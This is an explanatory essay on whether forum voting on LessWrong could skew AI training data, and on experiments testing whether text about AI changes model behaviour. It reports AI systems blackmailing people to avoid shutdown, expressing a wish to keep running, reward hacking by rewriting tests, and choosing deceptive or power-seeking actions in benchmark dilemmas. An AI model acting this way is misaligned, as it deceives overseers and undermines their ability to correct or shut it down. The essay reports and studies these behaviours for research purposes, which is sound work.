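A post may score highly because voters copied each other or simply because it was good. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added votes at random to comments on an unnamed news discussion site similar to Reddit, as reported in *Social Influence Bias*.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that the experiment covered 101,281 new comments between December 2010 and May 2011. The researchers gave 4,049 of them an immediate upvote and 1,942 an immediate downvote, and left the other 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 votes of their own, about three per comment.

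The extra votes were assigned at random, so the groups of comments should have been about equally good. But the next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to rate it positively, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average.

The artificial downvotes made no clear difference to final scores. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed them while others added upvotes to correct them, and the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor also says the artificial votes encouraged more people to vote, but found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter. At least part of the effect therefore came from people changing their opinion of a comment after seeing its score.

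Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, got different results on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked new posts and comments every two minutes and randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It cast some votes immediately and others up to an hour later. Four days afterwards, the program recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted the artificial votes.

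| What received the vote | Effect of a random upvote | Effect of a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant change | 37% lower |

Glenski and Weninger attribute the rise for Reddit posts mostly to visibility. An upvote moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Visibility can't explain the 25% rise on the other site, where comments appeared in chronological order. People there seem to have responded to the score itself.

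Both effects could occur on LessWrong, where readers see a post's score and the score affects its position. The front page uses the same ranking formula as Hacker News, a link-sharing site. In its commonly quoted form, the formula gives a post with p points and an age of t hours this rank:

(p − 1) / (t + 2)^1.8

With these settings, a post with 40 points after 24 hours ranks as high as one with 50 points after about 27.5 hours. A 25% higher score would therefore keep a post in the same place for only a few more hours, though some extra readers might vote in that time.

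### How far the result carries to alignment posts

Neither experiment tested whether voters favour old opinions. The researchers added votes regardless of what a comment argued, so the results show that early approval can grow whatever the comment's view. This would help a forum's early consensus only if the first people to vote on new posts tended to share it. That is plausible on LessWrong, where regular members probably see new posts first and have heavier votes, but it is an inference.

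The size of the effect is even less certain. A news comment takes a few seconds to read and, in the first experiment, received about three votes. A long technical post may receive dozens, from people who have spent half an hour on the argument and know something about the subject. *Culling the herd* (2016), a field experiment with ratings of films on demand, tentatively suggests that ratings are more resistant to herding when people can learn about quality from other sources. But readers who don't understand a difficult proof may rely on the score more than they would for a joke about a news story.

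Herding also seems to vary by subject. MIT News reports that the 2013 experiment found it in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, general news or fun. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether the difference came from how subjective or emotional a topic was. If so, herding might be more likely on a post about whether AI will kill everyone, which is closer to politics, than on a post about a training method, which is closer to IT.

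Some LessWrong members also vote in a way that works against herding. In the question post *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, one member describes strong-downvoting a post they would have weakly upvoted if its score had been lower. Several people replied that they also consider whether the current total is too high or too low. If enough members do this, a lucky early upvote makes later ones less likely. Others objected that a post's final score would then depend on the order in which people read it.

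Voting to move a post's score towards what the voter thinks it deserves may also hurt ideas that only a minority likes. One reply imagines a post that 45% of readers love and 55% find unremarkable. If everyone votes this way, the 55% can hold the score down. If the 55% don't vote, the post does well. The habit could therefore weaken the effect of early votes while strengthening the effect of majority opinion.

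### Agreement votes and the yearly review

LessWrong's separate agreement votes on comments could stop early opinion from becoming fixed in the scores, because they let a reader reject a conclusion without giving the comment less karma. The EA Forum adopted the feature two months after LessWrong and explained that agreement votes don't affect an author's karma. But readers can't cast these votes on posts, and StampyAI's dataset takes only posts from LessWrong.

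Each year, members also review posts from an earlier year. They nominate posts, write assessments and vote again, which lets them notice overlooked posts or criticise ones that have aged badly. These votes are separate from ordinary karma, so a filter based only on karma would miss the result.

### When would a higher score change the dataset?

Suppose early votes raise a post's score by 25%, from 40 karma to 50. A dataset builder who keeps every post with at least 3 karma includes it either way, and under a yes-or-no rule like WebText's, the extra 10 points give it no more weight. With a cutoff of 45, the builder keeps the post only if early votes raise its score.

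More generally, if the cutoff is T, a 25% lift changes the outcome only for posts whose score s would otherwise have been in this range:

T / 1.25 ≤ s < T

A 25% lift would bring posts with scores from 36 to 44 up to a cutoff of 45 or above. It would bring no posts up to a cutoff of 3, because it raises a score of 2 only to 2.5. Real lifts are uneven, though, and one extra vote can take a post from 2 to 3. This matters only if many posts finish near the cutoff.

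Glenski and Weninger found that at least half of Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, so a threshold of 3 is fairly selective there. LessWrong scores seem to be higher. Few of its posts have negative scores, although the description of the May 2026 crawl doesn't give the percentage below 3. In one saved list, six posts from the last day of 2025 had scores of 6, 8, 19, 27, 36 and 147. All six would pass a cutoff of 3, but only one would pass a cutoff of 45. Six posts are far too few for an estimate, but they show how the same cutoff can exclude many posts on one site and almost none on another.

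If most posts pass the filter, the mix of opinions in the dataset depends mainly on who chooses to write for the forum. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 posts discuss a disputed claim, with 800 supporting the established view and 200 opposing it. Without voter bias, 95% of each group would score at least 3, 20% would score at least 45, and another 5% would score from 36 to 44. With bias, voters raise the score of every supporting post by 25% and leave the scores of opposing posts unchanged.

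| Posts in the dataset | Supporting | Opposing | Supporting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Cutoff of 3, with or without the lift | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| Cutoff of 45, no lift | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Cutoff of 45, with the lift | 200 | 40 | 83% |

Even with a high cutoff and a boost to every post on one side, the share of supporting posts rises by only 3 percentage points. That share was already 80% before anyone voted, because most people who disagreed had not written for the forum.

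If a stronger voter bias also kept three quarters of the 40 successful opposing posts below the cutoff, only 10 would remain, and the supporting share would be 95%. How much a high cutoff matters therefore depends on how much voters penalise dissent, which no published study seems to have measured for alignment posts.

Researchers could make a reasonable attempt to test whether votes favour one side of a disputed claim using the May 2026 crawl. They could label posts by which side they take and compare the scores of posts with similar lengths and dates. They would also need to account for each author's karma at the time, which they could estimate from the scores of earlier posts. One side might still have written better posts, so people who couldn't see the scores or authors' names should rate the quality of the arguments. Readers with strong opinions about AI may find that difficult, so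 the study would need raters from both sides.

### A stricter filter can leave less forum text

A karma cutoff that applies only to forum posts shrinks the forum's share of training, because it removes nothing else from the corpus. Suppose LessWrong posts make up about 1 in 61,000 training tokens, as they would if each post were included once in a run like Olmo 3's. If a high cutoff keeps a quarter of the posts, and those are of average length, the share falls to about 1 in 240,000. The builder would have to include each remaining post four times to restore the original share. Popular posts could well be longer than average, in which case the share would fall less.

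A dataset builder could also sample posts in proportion to their scores. A 25% lift in score would then matter at every level, since a post with 50 karma would appear 25% more often than one with 40. WebText, OpenWebText2 and Dolma did not do this.

### Popular posts can leave more text on the web

Votes might increase a view's share of the web even if no dataset builder uses karma. Popular posts probably have a better chance of being among the three or so "curated" posts that LessWrong's staff email to subscribers each week. In January 2025 the list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and over half of them typically opened each email. Some of the extra readers may then quote the post, summarise it or write a reply.

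Posts can also spread in other forms. TurnTrout's essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) appeared on LessWrong on 2 March as a link to another page. Two days later, a podcast app listed a narrated version with the text of the essay's opening. A crawler could therefore find parts of the essay on at least three websites.

Some copying has little to do with popularity. GreaterWrong mirrors LessWrong posts whether or not readers liked them. LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* ("LessWrong.com news") also carries the English text of LessWrong posts on a Russian site. Mirroring every post gives the whole forum more pages on the web, but doesn't favour the popular side of an argument.

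Removing near-copies eliminates much of this repetition. A common method divides each page into short sequences of words and calculates how similar pages A and B are:

J(A, B) = number of sequences in both pages / number of different sequences in either page

The table applies OpenWebText's limit of 50% similarity to an invented essay with 1,000 different sequences.

| Other page | Sequences on that page | Shared with the essay | Similarity | Result |
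|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy with a menu added | 1,100 | 1,000 | 91% | One copy removed |
| Podcast page with the essay's opening | 150 | 100 | 10% | Both kept |
| Summary in different words | 200 | 10 | 1% | Both kept |

Some builders also remove repeated paragraphs, which could include the opening on the podcast page. They would still keep the summary, even if it made the same argument as the essay.

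Suppose two essays on opposite sides of a question are each 2,000 words long. Readers write ten 300-word summaries of the more popular essay and one of the other. After the builder removes the copies, the dataset contains 5,000 words for the popular side and 2,300 for the less popular one. The popular side has 68% of the text, although the essays were the same length and nobody filtered by karma.

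The example assumes that every summary repeats the argument. But a popular post also attracts rebuttals, which might add more text against its view than the summaries add for it. People may also summarise an essay because it is useful, and would have done so whatever its score.

The email list and the copied pages are well documented, but the claim that votes increase the amount of paraphrased text is an inference. To test it, researchers could find pairs of posts that raters judged equally good but whose final scores were very different. They could then search an open web crawl for later pages that restate each post's arguments, including pages that never link to LessWrong, and count how many support the post and how many criticise it.

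## Does the amount of text about AI change how a model behaves?

Any extra share of training that votes give some writing matters only if it changes the model. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add or remove training text about AI systems and how they behave, then compare the finished models.

### Turner's hypothesis

In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, wrote about the danger of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which predictions that AI will behave badly help to cause that behavior. A model trained on many blog posts predicting that powerful AI systems will have bad goals may draw on those predictions when it answers as an AI system itself. This could make it more likely to deceive people or resist being switched off.

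For this to happen, a model must apply facts from one setting to a very different one, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. To do so, it had to combine the two facts and apply them to itself.

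Role-play is another possible mechanism. A model given a prompt that resembles a story about a scheming AI may continue the story. Anthropic saw something similar while training Claude 4, which sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research. Anthropic thought this was probably because transcripts from that research had ended up in the training data. According to a reply under TurnTrout's post, the model's output included the name Jones Foods, a chicken company that the researchers had invented for their scenarios.

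Turner told the publication Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", but that the mechanism was probably real. Many failures that testers find in models closely match ones that alignment writers had predicted online. This may also be because the writers were right, or because testers look mostly for failures they have read about.

Models could also learn the same behaviour from text that has nothing to do with AI. Turner's essay cites a study that identified the training texts that most influenced a model's stated wish to keep running. One was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a reply to Turner, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the next text on the list was about a man dying of thirst and facing a snake. A model trained without any stories about AI could still learn from text like this that characters try to stay alive.

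### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, whose quality classifier had learned partly from upvoted Reddit answers, and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The models differed in how much text about AI they saw, and of what kind:

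- **Unfiltered.** This model trained on the web text as it was.
- **Filtered.** The team used its list of AI-related words and names to remove 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap.
- **Misalignment added.** The team added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, equal to about 1% of the tokens.
- **Alignment added.** The team added the same amount of text about AI systems behaving well.

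The models were tested on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action always offers something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model is asked to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to follow the developers'. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control.

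Articles, blog posts and podcast transcripts were the source of 2,671 questions. For each of these questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents included mock research papers, news stories and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters on AI safety and had no matching documents.

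| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents made by far the largest difference, and their effect carried over to questions they were not written for. The misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others, possibly because the unfiltered model had already been trained on a lot of text about dangerous AI, so a little more of it added less new information.

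Random choice would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% of the model with added misalignment text are both close to chance. Neither model had a strong overall tendency toward bad behaviour. The filtered model's 31% is further from chance, so a lack of knowledge about AI can't fully explain its better score.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is the most relevant result for ordinary web text, because nobody wrote that text for the experiment. But the filter removed far more than alignment research, so LessWrong could account for much of the 14-point difference on the article questions or almost none of it.

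### A surprise after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table shows results on the article questions. For the last column, the team told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

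| Synthetic text and when it was added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| None, filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misalignment, after midtraining | 74% | 43% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Alignment, after midtraining | 1% | 9% |

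The model trained on aligned documents still did better, at 9% compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The effect of filtering shrank to 6 points. But the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout training finished at 21%, 13 points below the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to steer away from it, and they cite earlier work that found something similar with toxic text.

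When the misaligned documents came late, the models showed no such benefit and stayed 8 or 9 points above the unfiltered one. So the same kind of text might help or harm depending on when it enters training. This would matter for forum writing, because a web crawl scatters LessWrong posts throughout pretraining, while a hand-picked alignment dataset is more likely to enter near the end. But each version was trained only once, so the reversal could be partly chance.

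Under the same prompt, the Allen Institute's open model OLMo-2 7B made the misaligned choice 8% of the time, and its successor did so 13% of the time. As far as is known, nobody had deliberately added documents about well-behaved AI to either model's training data. Ordinary differences in training can apparently reduce misaligned choices as much as Tice and colleagues' aligned documents did, and their 34% baseline may be high for a model of this size.

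### How far these results reach

A two-option question measures which of two given actions a model picks. It doesn't show whether the model would think of the bad action unprompted or carry it out over many steps. The 6.9-billion-parameter models couldn't handle realistic tasks of that kind, and they are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

Post-training was also simpler than at a large company. It included no reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. A company that trained directly against those behaviours might remove more of the difference.

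Other results in the same paper suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. The aligned documents hardly changed the models' scores for traits such as openness and agreeableness. Documents closely resembling the test questions worked well, but fiction worked much worse. The fiction included public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a loyal AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. It may have worked worse because much of a long story is plot and scenery, or because the models were too small to generalize from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

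### Documents about reward hacking

The Anthropic study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that descriptions of a behaviour can make it more common. The behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by breaking the spirit of a request, for instance by rewriting the test that checks its code instead of fixing the code.

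Researchers generated two sets of documents about an imaginary world. In one set, Claude always games its rewards when it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed this tendency without giving examples of it. Both sets used words like "reward" and "reinforcement learning" about equally often, so any difference between the models trained on them should come from what the documents claimed, not from their topic.

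The team continued training several models on either 149.9 million tokens of the first set or 92.3 million of the second, going through each set three times. They then gave the models tasks that included a temptation, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude games rewards" | After "Claude never does" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
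| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The figures are rates of reward hacking as judged by another language model. Some of the criteria were vague, and a harmless answer could meet them by using pretentious language. In one mid-sized model, the first set of documents produced no increase, and the team couldn't explain why.

More realistic post-training removed most of the damage. Attempts to overwrite the tests, already rare, fell to zero or close to it. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may have been noise. In a further experiment, the team took models whose reward-seeking had almost vanished after post-training and trained them in an environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward much more often. Further training can therefore bring back an influence that post-training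 appears to have removed.

### Stories and principles for Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach to the question. Claude 4 had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working through a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, and some models tried to blackmail that person.

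The Anthropic team's explanation is close to Turner's. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included hardly any cases of the model using tools and acting on its own. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

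Researchers tested this by adding text that showed AI in a better light. Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) clearly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

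Stories worked for Anthropic, although they had mostly failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were more capable, which may have helped them generalize from particular plots. Its stories also described the AI character's reasoning, and many showed the character handling criticism calmly or setting limits in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those features were necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

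Including reasons also helped when the team trained on example conversations instead of documents. About 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in dilemmas much like the test lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the *user* has the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

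If explanations teach models more than examples of behaviour do, a forum full of arguments could influence models out of proportion to its size. This is a guess, because the comparison used specially written conversations, while LessWrong posts are essays that aren't addressed to an assistant.

The effect of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents encouraged too. Although the experiments show that good text can improve a model, they don't show which text caused the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction most likely led the model to predict that AI would behave badly, but they didn't test this by removing science fiction from pretraining.

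### The case for not worrying

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, published before the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the AI Futures Project argues that post-training does far more than pretraining to determine a model's values. The group, which produced *AI 2027*, has a stake in the question because its critics say that such scenarios could cause the behaviour they describe.

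The group's main example is Claude, which mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be and rarely like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet care less about. The group expects pretraining to matter still less as companies use more computing power for reinforcement learning. It thinks the greater danger is that training on hard problems teaches a model to pursue success and power, regardless of what was in its pretraining data.

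The group accepts that Hu and colleagues found a real effect, but doubts that it matters much in practice. Hu's team at Anthropic concentrated the documents at the end of training, which made them much more prominent than the same text would be if scattered through a web crawl. Ordinary post-training then removed most of the effect. The group also considers any one scenario it writes "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AI.

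The argument about concentration has only partly held up. Tice and colleagues scattered both aligned and misaligned documents through pretraining, and the aligned ones still made a large difference after post-training. The misaligned ones did no lasting harm, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project would have predicted.

The argument about post-training is strongest for situations that post-training covers. A commenter on the page objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is unfamiliar enough, and Kutasov and colleagues later reached much the same conclusion about blackmail. Claude's good behavior in ordinary chats is therefore weak evidence of how it acts in situations its training didn't cover.

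Whether a forum's text is also too small a share of the training data to matter depends on when the model sees it. In a run like that of Tice and colleagues, the 96.4 million tokens of LessWrong posts in Harley-ml's dataset would make up about 1 token in 5,700, while the team's synthetic documents made up a share 57 times as large. But most of the change that Hu and colleagues saw came within the first 59 million tokens, which is less text than LessWrong has. However, the models saw their documents at the end of pretraining, and the documents all made the same few claims, whereas LessWrong posts cover many subjects and often contradict each other.

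### Larger models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these doubts on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. It trained one copy of the model on 230,000 aligned documents from Tice and colleagues' collection, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of misaligned documents from that collection. A third copy got neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, but not safety training, which could have obscured the differences between them.

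On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests with ordinary chats, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third model. The model trained on misaligned documents did best on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on aligned documents was less likely to blackmail. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that could be solved only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

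OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour later. If so, the topic of a text can matter more than its message. This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' findings, since their two sets of documents shared a topic but changed the models' behaviour in opposite directions. However, their documents contained claims about Claude by name, and most of the effect also disappeared under realistic post-training.

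In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how later training can undo the effects of earlier documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about assistants that follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about assistants that always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, so the examples gave no evidence about which principle to follow.

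A model of about 110 billion parameters, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed it in 90% of new cases where the principles conflicted. When the team repeated the experiment with 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

Yet the two versions of the model talked about the charter in much the same way, knowing its rules about equally well and endorsing it about equally often. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a smaller model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. So a model's behaviour may change without changing what it says. Most of the experiments here measure behaviour, so they may underestimate how much of a forum's language and opinions survives post-training.

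Documents also worked less well as a substitute for examples. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the practice examples, the 110-billion-parameter model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them. The task was artificial, most conditions were run only once, and the researchers expect the largest companies to have better methods.

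Training a model to cheat on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Two attempts to prevent this by training on documents have also failed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent it in a 70-billion-parameter model. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents didn't prevent it either.

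### Does it matter when the model sees the text?

OpenAI added its documents after pretraining and suggested that the effects of text added earlier might last longer. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found some support for this. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of the documents. In each comment, an assistant considers what it has just read in light of a written set of values. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text.

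Models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never covered. A model trained on them only at the end of pretraining did no better than one trained without them. The advantage of starting early grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points with a smaller model and 100 billion tokens to 19 points with the larger model. However, adding the comments late was enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

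Tice and colleagues found that documents seen late in training produced most of the effect, at least before post-training. The studies may disagree because they tested different things. Many of the documents in Tice and colleagues' study closely matched the test questions, and recent exposure probably helps with familiar material. Minder and colleagues looked for values that would carry over to new situations, and such values may take longer to form.

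Their method also depends on post-training that connects the assistant to the voice in the comments. The benefits shrank when they used post-training data that didn't match that voice. Many pretraining runs include forum posts from the start, but those posts are written in thousands of different voices, and none is marked as the assistant's.

### Opinions about alignment are a different kind of text

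These experiments vary how documents portray AI systems or which principles they set out for an AI to follow. Many disputes on LessWrong are about neither. For example, two posts may describe the same models behaving the same way but disagree about whether current training methods will work on more intelligent systems. A model could adopt the more pessimistic view and still choose the aligned action in every question that Tice and colleagues asked. It could also learn bad behaviour from science fiction without adopting any view on how difficult alignment is.

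Replying to TurnTrout, Daniel Tan suggested training a small model on gloomy documents, such as Yudkowsky's writing, to see whether it becomes more misaligned. None of the studies described here ran this experiment, which would use text closer to what appears on the forums. Tice and colleagues labelled a corpus that includes real LessWrong posts, but the documents they added to training were synthetic. Tan's experiment would measure only the model's behaviour, so its opinions would need a separate test.

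Arguments may also affect a model differently from descriptions. Baines and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn facts imperfectly from documents that contain negations. If the same is true of opinions, a rebuttal that repeats the claim it denies may correct it less than you would expect from the rebuttal's length. On a forum where people quote each other before disagreeing, this could favour the most discussed view, whether the discussion is friendly or hostile.

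None of these studies varied karma. The models that Tice and colleagues compared all trained on pages that had passed the same quality classifier, so any influence Reddit votes had on that classifier was the same for every model. To isolate the effect of forum votes, researchers could collect LessWrong posts about one disputed claim and train three otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text, one on high-karma posts, one on low-karma posts and one on a random selection. After the same post-training, they would ask each model about the claim in many different wordings. If the high-karma model consistently gave answers closer to the forum's majority view than the random-selection model did across repeated runs, the votes would have made a difference.

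Doing this from the start of pretraining would take a lot of computing, since each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on advanced AI chips. Adding the posts in midtraining would take much less, but it would make them far more prominent than they are in an ordinary web crawl.

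## Do models repeat the forum's views when they reason about alignment?

The experiments by Tice and colleagues measured which actions models chose, not the views they express about alignment, so they don't show whether models repeat the forum's views. A direct test would ask current models, LessWrong members, machine-learning researchers and the public the same disputed questions, then compare the models' answers with each group's. No published study seems to have done this. The nearest one covers a single question, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and compares the models only with researchers.

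### A 10% chance of catastrophe

People in the field often call that chance p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites guesses of 0% from Yann LeCun and about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, both AI researchers, and almost 100% from Yudkowsky.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question came from a 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers answered it. Kauk gave the models no web access, asked each one five times and averaged its answers.

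| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Judging by the paper's reliability figures, averaging makes the models' answers look only about a quarter more alike than single answers would.

The 10% figure is not specific to LessWrong. It lies between the researchers' median and their mean, and is about the probability that Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* for AI causing an existential catastrophe. A model trained only on news reports about surveys could have given the same figure. Among people who discuss AI safety for a living, 10% may be low. *P(doom) ranges from 10 to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post about guests on AI safety podcasts, puts it at the bottom of the range, though its author accepts that sceptics such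 as LeCun rarely appear on those shows.

The models' answers resembled the forum's views more closely when Kauk asked what would cause the catastrophe. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and rarely chose malicious use or accidents inside organisations. But Kauk had no researchers' answers to compare with these. The wording of the options may also have influenced the answers. The description of lost control mentioned "agents far more intelligent than humans", which fits a question about extinction better than the propaganda and censorship listed under malicious use.

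About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the 10% figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and is more plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training.

### Different developers, different wording

Estimates differed only modestly by developer region. Chinese models' odds were about 25% higher than American models', which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. A joint test across all regions was inconclusive. Kauk asked only in English, however, and Chinese models might answer differently in Chinese. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' ratings of political figures varied with both the developer's region and the language of the prompt.

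The estimate varied more with price, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the risk, more memorized text from alignment writers, or both. Kauk's data can't separate these explanations. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's best estimate, but the top of its 90% range rose by 2.7 percentage points between medium and maximum reasoning.

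Polls with other wordings have produced different numbers. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, five models chose from fixed ranges, and three picked 26–50%. That question assumed superintelligent AI and compared disempowered humans to pet cats. In another poll, Opper told 49 models to reason for themselves instead of parroting someone else's estimate, and the combined answer was 10% to 20%. These are a software company's informal polls, and their questions covered somewhat different outcomes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) warns more generally that models are poorly suited to simulating human survey answers.

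A model's attitude to AI also depends on the kind of question it is asked. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on careers, study or investments usually put AI first when they mentioned it. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. These answers differ from the pessimism that people associate with LessWrong, but the two are compatible, since a person can think AI is dangerous and still expect it to pay well.

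Models have sounded most like the community around these forums when giving advice about doing good. In May 2026 an EA Forum member asked ten versions of leading models which jobs are morally best, and seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second. Claude showed this tendency no more than ChatGPT or Gemini did. The member also asked where the models would donate money. The answers sounded less like effective altruism when a relative outside the movement asked that question in her own words, and the member later added a warning that the results depended on the prompt more than expected.

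One reader of that test suggested that hardly anyone asks which cause is best in general, and that much of the good writing on the question comes from people close to the movement. A model could sound like a member by giving the most common answer to an unusual question. The same could happen with scheming, where an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Although LessWrong is a tiny part of the web, it probably accounts for much of what people have written about scheming. Something similar happens in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supplies up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

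### What a proper comparison would need

Researchers need to know what the forum thinks before they can say that a model agrees with it. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* provides some evidence. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put disputed statements to visitors to the EA Forum and separately to 14 researchers. One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The forum's voters mostly agreed (84%), while the researchers were split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

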